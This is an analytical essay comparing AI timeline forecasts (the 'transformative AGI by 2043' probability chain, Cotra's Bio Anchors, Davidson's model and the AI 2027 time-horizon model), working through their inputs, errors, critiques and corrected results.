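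Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics, and Ted Sanders is a physicist by training who works at OpenAI. They call the contest's target "transformative AGI" and stress how demanding it is. It excludes a superhuman system that costs more than a human worker, as well as a cheap system with large gaps in its abilities. They expected "stunning advancements" in AI before 2043 and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%.

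| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| 2. A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Massive growth in the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
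| 7. No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities correctly, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeed. Each of the last five steps can succeed even if a disruption occurs, as long as it doesn't delay transformative AGI past the deadline. For example, they estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, but only a 30% chance that war would cause such a delay.

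AI already learns many things faster than people do, but in the second step Sanders was thinking of skills that a system can learn only by acting in the world and seeing what happens. A program can play huge numbers of games of Go against itself in a few days, but he could not see how one would learn to be an excellent swimming instructor that way. If the right algorithms arrived in 2038, AI would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job.

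### The estimate behind the 16%

The running-cost step has the lowest probability of the ten, and it depends on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed about a million operations a second for each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a brain would perform 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.

A rough calculation shows why this made low running costs look unlikely. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, matching the brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the $25 target. Even with the paper's hypothetical future chip, which is 100 times as cost-effective as the H100, better software would still have to cut the cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

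Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the first AGI systems might need anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second, rather than exactly as much computation as a brain. But only the lower part of that range is cheap enough. A commenter on their forum post, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, tried their online calculator and found that the answer depended heavily on the probability of needing less than a thousandth as much computation as a brain.

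Kokotajlo objected that the median was far too high. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he recalls that it was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above what it took to run GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but his figure is plausible. A model that uses 250 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The paper's figure for the brain is 8.3 to 9.3 orders of magnitude above what such a model needs to produce one token a second, and 7 to 8 above what it needs to produce 20.

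GPT-4 could not do most jobs, and a system that could might need far more computation, so the gap alone does not refute the estimate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave more direct reasons for doubt. He argued that, by the paper's figures, reproducing the brain's visual system would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet machines already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Self-driving cars ran on roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, whereas the paper's method implies they would need 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ if driving uses 1% of the brain.

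Sanders called the driving example an "excellent argument" but was reluctant to change his estimate much. He said the cars were still much worse than people at learning new routes and handling rare situations, and that those abilities might need several orders of magnitude more computation. With the same wide margin of error he and Allyn-Feuer had used for AGI, their method would have predicted 10¹⁴ to 10²³ operations a second for driving, so the real figure was at the very bottom of the range. He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate for the brain somewhat, partly because it relied on the size of an artificial network that imitates a single nerve cell, and a smaller network might be enough.

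Carlsmith's earlier, separate work for Open Philanthropy gave a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. At that figure, a single H100 would be enough.

### Correcting one step, then its neighbours

Correcting the running-cost step alone can raise the total from 0.4% to at most 2.5%, which it reaches if the step becomes certain. Even if the computation estimate were a hundred million times too high, transformative AGI by 2043 would still look very unlikely, although the "<1%" in the paper's title would be wrong.

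With a modest correction, the total would still be below the 1% in the paper's title. Sanders thought that lowering the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the running-cost step, which gives a total of 0.65% to 0.9%.

The evidence against the estimate also bears on the first two steps. If machines match people at a task with a tiny fraction of the computation the paper attributes to the brain, existing algorithms are better than the paper implies. And if each copy of a system is cheap to run, developers can train more copies at once, which should help it learn faster. Raising the algorithms step to 90% and the learning step to 80%, while treating low running costs as certain, brings the overall probability to 7.5%. Treating all three steps as certain brings it to 10.4%.

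Sanders said that a lower computation estimate would have little effect on the later steps, because they are already conditional on AI costing less than $25 an hour to run. But that condition doesn't specify how much less. An AI worker that costs $2.50 an hour meets it with a tenth of the computing power that one costing $25 would use on the same chips. If AGI needs far less computation than the paper's estimate, it will probably cost well under $25 an hour, and the world will need fewer new chip factories and power stations.

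The probabilities for the derailment steps depend on when transformative AGI would otherwise arrive. Sanders explained that he and Allyn-Feuer gave delays a high chance of mattering because they expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period. He agreed that disruptions would be much less likely to push it past the deadline if it were easy enough to build that it would arrive early.

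The table adds these changes one after another. The new probabilities are only illustrative.

| Cumulative change | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Published figures | 0.4% |
| Running costs certain | 2.5% |
| Algorithms at 90%, learning speed at 80% | 7.5% |
| Chips and power at 80% | 13% |
| Risk of each derailment halved | 22% |

The final figure is 55 times the published one. The change to the running-cost step accounts for a factor of 6.25, and the changes to the other steps account for a further factor of 8.8.

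### The steps in late 2026

Running costs have changed the most. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall 100,000-fold in about four and a half years. But the trend covers only what AI can already do, so it cannot show what the first system able to do nearly every job will cost to run.

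An AI worker could also be expensive even if each answer is cheap, since an agent may use a great deal of computation on one task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to pay twelve people $25 an hour for eight hours. Its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So a probability of 16% now looks too low for this step, but the step is not yet certain.

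The algorithms step looks stronger too, given the progress of AI agents in software and mathematics, but the paper requires competence at nearly all human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its work.

Self-driving cars are a useful test of the step on learning speed in the physical world because Sanders said in advance how they would affect his views. He would not change his forecast if robotaxis were widespread in the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, but he would raise it if they drove better than people by many measures or quickly learned to drive in new places. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week and that, by the company's own analysis, they were involved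 in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that Sanders expected to cause trouble. These results give him some reason to raise his probability for the learning step, but not to treat it as settled.

Robotaxis are also progress on the robot step, but they do only one job. Sanders argued that robot bodies would hold back automation even if human-level AI already existed. His evidence was that companies rarely use remotely operated robots, although he thought plenty of people would happily control one for a dollar an hour. Cheaper language models do not weaken this argument, and there is much less reason to raise the probability of this step than of the first three.

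Chip and power production is growing. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, but said that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting growth. Whether production will grow enough depends on how much computation each AI worker needs, so this step is hard to judge separately from the disputed estimate of that amount.

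Most of the period that the five derailment steps cover is still to come. The forecast will remain unresolved until transformative AGI arrives or 2043 begins.

### Why the answer stays low

The forecast stays low even after a huge error in one input is corrected, because the other nine steps still reduce the total. If those steps are separate obstacles, this supports the sceptic, since somebody who brings down running costs still has to build robots and power stations. But if several of the probabilities are low because of the same mistaken assumption, correcting only one of them leaves most of the error in place.

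Christiano mainly objected that many of the steps are not strict requirements, because success in one area can make up for weakness in another. A very capable AI could do useful physical work with mediocre robots, and efficient algorithms need fewer chips. As an analogy for the method, he used five independent, normally distributed quantities. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but multiplying the chances that each quantity is above its own average gives only 3%.

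Sanders replied that his probabilities were conditional, so he had allowed for the links between steps. That answers the charge that he treated the steps as independent, the first mistake in Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, but not Christiano's objection that some of the steps are unnecessary. Sanders had a better reply on computation, where the paper does consider a wide range of computing needs before settling on 16%. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism on this point.

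Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that the paper has five steps for events that could disrupt progress and none for events that could speed it up. He suggested an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superhuman AI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline, the total probability rises to 14.5%. (He got 14.2% because he rounded intermediate results.) At 1% each, it rises to 3.3%, which is still a larger increase than making the running-cost step certain would produce.

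Such small probabilities matter so much because, on the paper's figures, about 99% of possible worlds would miss the 2043 deadline even without a derailment. The commenter acknowledged that many of those worlds would miss it by decades, which makes them hard to bring back on schedule. Even so, Sanders accepted that including these events was "very reasonable" and would lead to much higher numbers.

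The answer is low partly because of the contest's definition, and correcting the computation estimate does not change that. Schukraft and Favaloro were ultimately interested in the danger that advanced AI might pose to humanity's survival. A commenter argued that an expensive superhuman AGI could already pose that danger without good robots. Dropping the steps on running costs and robots raises the overall probability to 4.2%, and also dropping the steps on chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders agreed that he would have given a higher probability for a less demanding target.

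The case therefore supports the sceptics' claim that cheap, capable software would not be enough to automate nearly all work by 2043, but it gives little support to a probability as low as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. The outcome may not do much to show whether that figure or the illustrative 22% was the better forecast. Transformative AGI arriving by 2043 would favour 22% by 55 to one, but its failure to arrive by then would favour 0.4% by only about 1.3 to one.

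## The Bio Anchors forecast and its wrong growth rate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their forecast by multiplying probabilities. Other forecasters start with a quantity that grows every year, such as the computation companies can afford, and estimate when there will be enough of it to train advanced AI. The date depends on how much is needed and how fast the supply grows, and an error in the growth rate can shift it far more than an error in the amount needed.

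The best-known forecast of this kind is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that date about 20 years too late and attributed the error mainly to one growth rate.

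### From the brain to a date

Cotra asked when some project would be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using the human brain as a guide. The brain's own "training" could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution, and the computation involved differs by many orders of magnitude, so she used six hypotheses, or anchors, and gave each a probability. The table combines her probabilities with the median requirements from Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of her report.

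| Anchor | What training requires | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from stretches of experience of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from stretches of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
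| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from stretches of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. It can be very short for a system that predicts the next word, but might be months long for one that plans research projects. For the three network anchors, Cotra multiplied the computation per second of experience by the length of the horizon and by the number of examples needed. She put the computation per second at about 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain. With a horizon a thousand times longer, training takes about a thousand times as much computation,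 and Cotra called the horizon her "biggest source of uncertainty".

She then estimated how fast the supply would grow. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that every two to three years, algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Effective compute, the quantity that has to reach the required level, is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress.

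According to Epoch AI, the model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that these results were close to her overall view at the time.

### Where the low figure came from

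Alexander used John Crox's 2025 review of a later model built on Cotra's to compare her assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. By Alexander's account, Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which made training 3.0 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she did not account for training runs getting longer, which also added to growth.

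Her main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra thought this rate was too fast for transformative AI, because image classification was a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to improve on directly. Researchers couldn't work directly on a transformative model in the same way, since none existed, and such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also had a colleague's summary of an older study, which found halving times of 13 to 36 months across six fields. She therefore lengthened the halving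 time to two to three years, a gain of about 1.3-fold a year.

Cotra's reasons for adjusting the study's rate were sensible, but she adjusted it in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that later research measured algorithmic progress at speeds that varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found the simplest savings, while much more remained to improve at the frontier of AI. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of Cotra's error came from the study's rate and 30% from her adjustment to it.

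Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", had spent less time on them than on any of her other main inputs, and expected many readers to prefer a different figure.

### Why growth mattered more than the anchors

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The middle of Cotra's range was close to 10³⁵, which is 12 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, the time needed to cross N orders of magnitude is

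years = N / log₁₀(g)

The table applies this formula to several growth rates, counting from 2020.

| Yearly growth | Time to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Date | Extra time if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 years | 2050 | 2.5 years |
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 8.3-fold (3.6-fold with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 years | 2033 | 1.1 years |
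| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 | 1.0 year |

Changing the annual growth rate from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the date forward by ten years. Cotra would have had to overestimate the requirement by a factor of about 300,000 for that error to have the same effect. The requirement and the starting level each enter the calculation once, but the growth rate applies every year. After 12 years, the faster rate produces almost half a million times as much effective compute as the slower one.

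The 3.6-fold figure does not reproduce Cotra's forecast, since it leads to 2042. Her assumptions for the years after 2025, as Epoch AI summarises them, multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, which leads to 2050. The higher figure may reflect the early 2020s, when she expected spending to rise faster. If 2.5-fold is the fairer description, she also seriously underestimated the growth of physical computation, which she put at 1.9-fold a year and which was measured at 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress would then account for only a little over half of the error, and correcting it alone would give 2036. Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, which is more convincing if Cotra's starting point was 3.6-fold.

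Constant growth is a simplification. Growth slows in Cotra's model because the model limits spending and the fall in chip prices. If growth were 10.7-fold until the end of 2026 and 3.6-fold afterwards, the 12 orders of magnitude would take until about 2036 instead of 2032. Progress can also speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, although the index doesn't measure effective compute.

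The anchors drew much more ridicule than the growth rates. To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra treated the average ancestor as having the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Yet this anchor had little influence on the date. A rough check, which averages the exponents of the six medians by weight and ignores their spread, gives 10³⁴·⁵, almost exactly the requirement of the medium-horizon anchor alone. Dropping the evolution anchor lowers the average exponent by 0.8, which brings the date forward by about 18 months at 3.6-fold annual growth. Dropping the lifetime anchor raises it by 0.4 and delays the date by about eight months.

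Epoch AI's explanation gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's text. This discrepancy is also almost harmless, because swapping the two weights moves the forecast date by about six months.

The anchors offset one another because Cotra had placed some well above the middle of the range and others well below it, but this was not guaranteed. A forecaster who chose only the short or the long horizon could have made an error as large as the one about growth, because the two horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, or nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth. The growth rates were not averaged in a similar way. Cotra used one central forecast for each component, and her errors about algorithms, spending and the length of training runs all made her forecast later.

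### Davidson's model and Crox's two corrections

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Bio Anchors in 2023 to include AI's contribution to AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement but divided research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. This automation speeds up progress in software and chips, which makes it possible to train more capable AI.

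A central input is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) gives a best guess of 10,000 times as much.

Alexander writes that Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that Crox got 2030 after putting Epoch AI's growth figures into the model. But according to Crox's review, he made two corrections, and the growth rates accounted for only about half of the second change.

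Crox began with a version of the model that gave 2040 as the date when AI could automate the whole economy. In that version, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. He raised this to about 12-fold, slightly above Alexander's figure, and that correction alone moved the date to late 2034.

His other correction lowered the training requirement. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so AI that could already do 2.5% was closer to full automation than Davidson had assumed. This reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. This correction alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. With both corrections, the model's date was late 2028, and Crox's average across three scenarios was 2030.

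Here the mistake about the compute requirement moved the date further than the mistake about growth. This is consistent with the formula, because the requirement fell by almost four orders of magnitude, and each takes about 2.5 years at the original growth rate. The separate effects of the two corrections add up to about 13 years, but making both brings the date forward by only about 11, because lowering the requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing faster.

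The correction to the growth rate has better evidence than the 2.5% correction. Epoch AI's growth figures come from data on many AI systems, although algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than physical computation. The 2.5% is Crox's own estimate, based loosely on a benchmark of research tasks and interviews with researchers, and he called it the more debatable correction. Someone who accepts the growth figures but not the 2.5% would move the date to 2034 rather than 2030.

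### What the critics got right

Yudkowsky attacked Bio Anchors in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thought the computation done by brains or evolution was almost no guide to how much AI would need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, and a yearly rate of algorithmic progress could not represent such a change.

Alexander answers that no such change had happened by early 2026. AI had improved mainly through larger training runs and better training methods, as Cotra assumed. One reply to his article argued that reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, were the kind of new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had already considered these models and thought their effect was too small to explain an error this large. The acceleration in Epoch AI's index roughly coincided with their arrival,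 which suggests that they mattered. But even without counting them, effective compute had grown far more than Cotra assumed.

Yudkowsky argued that transformative AI would come before 2050 if existing methods succeeded quickly, or if they were slow and researchers found something better in the meantime. Bio Anchors estimated only one route in this disjunctive argument. Cotra recognised the problem and said that her model probably gave too low a probability for later dates, because it left out other ways of building transformative AI, and too high a probability for early ones, because it left out obstacles such as regulation.

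The same reply to Alexander objected to his defence of the anchors with the example of a hypothetical economist whose growth forecast allows for the return of Christ at one extreme and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. The extremes might cancel, but a prime minister who read the forecast would have good reason to distrust the rest of it. David Roodman had raised a related concern before Cotra published. In a review of her draft from April 2020, posted with *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he mainly criticised the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

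Given this objection, the cancellation shows that the date did not depend much on the strangest anchors, but not that the middle of the range was right. Nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI takes. Alexander's evidence that the requirement was about right is that the corrected model gives a date close to what well-informed people expected in 2026, which only compares the model with other forecasts, not with the event itself.

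The blogger nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model could depend mostly on one or two rough guesses. He argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Chip progress turned out not to be the problem, but he also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers and very little research.

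Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained why the model's probabilities did not reflect this. Cotra gave the training requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for the halving times of chip prices and algorithmic requirements, so Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident. He also predicted faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

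The formula of total probability shows how much this could matter. The model gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. If a reader in 2020 had put a 20% chance on 10.7-fold growth, and thought such growth would make the chance of arrival by the early 2030s 50%, her overall probability would have been 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. Her median arrival date would have moved much less. Cotra let readers change the inputs in a spreadsheet and published conservative and aggressive versions, but readers who wanted a probability that allowed for uncertainty about growth had to calculate it themselves.

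### Inputs chosen to fit an expected answer

All these corrections assume that Cotra would have kept her other inputs if she had known the right growth rate. A commenter on Alexander's article doubted this. He suspected that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. He attributed this to the motivated thinking that affects most people, not to deliberate deception.

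Alexander had raised this suspicion in *Biological Anchors* (2022), an earlier article about the report, where he discussed Charles Platt's observation that people tend to predict advanced AI about 30 years ahead, whatever year it is. Cotra's model gave 2052, which was 32 years after she wrote. It also agreed with several surveys and other forecasts. That agreement is reassuring if the forecasters worked independently, but it is weak evidence if they were all drawn to the same comfortable number.

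The commenter pointed out that Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, largely, she said, because of further thought and discussion rather than events in the world. She listed several reasons, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable person could therefore have used the same model in 2020 and reached an earlier date. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less suspicious. He said Cotra had used almost the only relevant study available, her other inputs were roughly right, and the forecast would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the study's rate upwards.

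The anchors are some evidence for Alexander's view. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach even the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ operations by about 2038. To keep a date of 2050 at that rate, Cotra would have needed a requirement of about 10⁵⁴ operations, ten trillion times her highest anchor, and no weighting of the six anchors could have produced that. She could still have kept the date by assuming that growth would soon slow sharply, so the commenter's explanation remains possible, but it is harder to believe that a few small adjustments would have been enough.

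If he is right, correcting the growth rate does not make Bio Anchors a good forecast of transformative AI in the early 2030s. Cotra would have chosen the compute requirement partly because it gave an acceptable date at slow growth. The requirement would then be unsupported, and so would any new date calculated from it. The evidence that effective compute grew much faster than she expected would still be a reason for anyone who had believed in the slower rate to expect transformative AI sooner. We would need a better estimate of the requirement to say how much sooner.

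## The AI 2027 timelines model and its corrected bugs

Cotra's forecast was too late, but a model that another group of forecasters published in April 2025 risked being too early. In almost half of its simulations, AI's abilities grow faster and faster until they become infinite. Critics soon found mistakes in the model, and the forecasters reran it to measure how much the corrections changed the result.

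The model supported *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors. A leading company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027, and AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task follows within about a year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained why they found such an early date plausible. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

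### From 15 minutes to ten years

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. Most of the later debate was about the simpler one, which extends a trend in AI time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had reported that horizons were growing exponentially.

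| Input (central estimate) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they keep the same pace | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |

The horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year, so ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 months. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better AI internally than they have released.

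These figures assume that AI research continues at its 2024 pace. The last part of the model shortens them, because AI that is better at coding should speed up the research that improves it. This feedback applies to every simulation, so even the "steady" version accelerates in calendar time. The forecasters ran the model many times, drawing most inputs at random from a range to allow for uncertainty. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

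### A curve that always reaches infinity

The accelerating version has an odd property. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date does not depend on the starting horizon or the target. In this model, AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would pass a horizon of a trillion years by the same date.

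The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year target from different starting points, before any speed-up from AI assistance.

| Starting horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulations use the other two curves, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

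The result survives a sixty-billion-fold change in an input because the formula guarantees it, so its survival doesn't show that it is robust. A robust result holds under reasonable alternatives to the premises. METR's measurement of what AI could do in 2025 has almost no influence on when the accelerating curve reaches the target. The same is true of the choice of target. Jurkovic's is about 80 times shorter than Lifland's, which brings the date forward by more than two years on the steady curve but only about eight months on the accelerating one.

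The date also depends heavily on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which makes the horizon infinite after 25 to 90 months. The rate matters just as much, since the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if the rate is 5% instead of 10%, and after 30 months if it is 15%. The April model fixed the rate at exactly 10% in every accelerating simulation, so its range of dates did not include uncertainty about one of its most influential inputs.

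*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the nanosecond test by arguing that the speed of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Under this rule, a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double for the first time, and would become infinite after 163 years instead of 45 months.

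This is a fair answer to the absurd example. The blogger Zvi similarly argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the forecasters chose their probabilities of acceleration for AI at its 2025 level, so the model should break if someone starts it much earlier. But the answer gives no reason to believe the 10%.

### What supports the acceleration

Lifland and Jurkovic expected doublings to get faster for several reasons. In METR's data, the doubling time was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 but only 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, although the second figure came from few data points. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

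Another argument for acceleration, made in a footnote, was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this is evidence against acceleration. If older models waited longer for release, companies finished them earlier than the release dates suggest, so the progress since then took more time. The authors withdrew the argument. This left acceleration with less support but did not show that it was unlikely, and by December 2025 the authors thought they should have given it a probability above 45%.

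Their main reason by then was one they had originally doubted. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because a horizon measures tasks by how long people take. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computation and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential curve. Titotal rejects the idea of an infinite horizon, arguing that a person with enough time could accomplish almost anything.

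Even if the argument is right, it does not establish when the acceleration starts. The authors accept that horizons could grow almost exponentially until shortly before the end, though they think a gradual change is more likely. Lifland told Filan (2026), in the AXRP podcast episode *50*, that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations.

He had tried to check the 10% against his intuitions by estimating how much harder some doublings were than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hour-long with week-long tasks implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier, and his comparison of week-long with year-long tasks implied about 30%. By these estimates, no single rate fits the whole range, and the model's curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones.

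METR's graph had only 11 points, too few to determine which growth curve is right. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, but endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
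|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve with help from AI research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Milder acceleration that never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at about ten hours | Never | Never |

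The choice of curve changes the predicted date far more than any mistake critics found in the code. Early dates are also hard to dismiss, since five of the six curves reach both targets within about ten years.

### The bug in the research speed-up

Titotal found the most consequential coding mistake by running the model backwards. The model represents AI's help with research as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. Lifland set the multiplier at 1.1 for early 2025, meaning that progress was 10% faster than it would have been without AI, and at 8.5 for the first superhuman coder. The model gave a multiplier of around 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down that year and that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

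Titotal concluded that the equation was a bad one. The authors looked into it and found that the code did not contain the equation Lifland had intended. He wanted the extra speed to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give

- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

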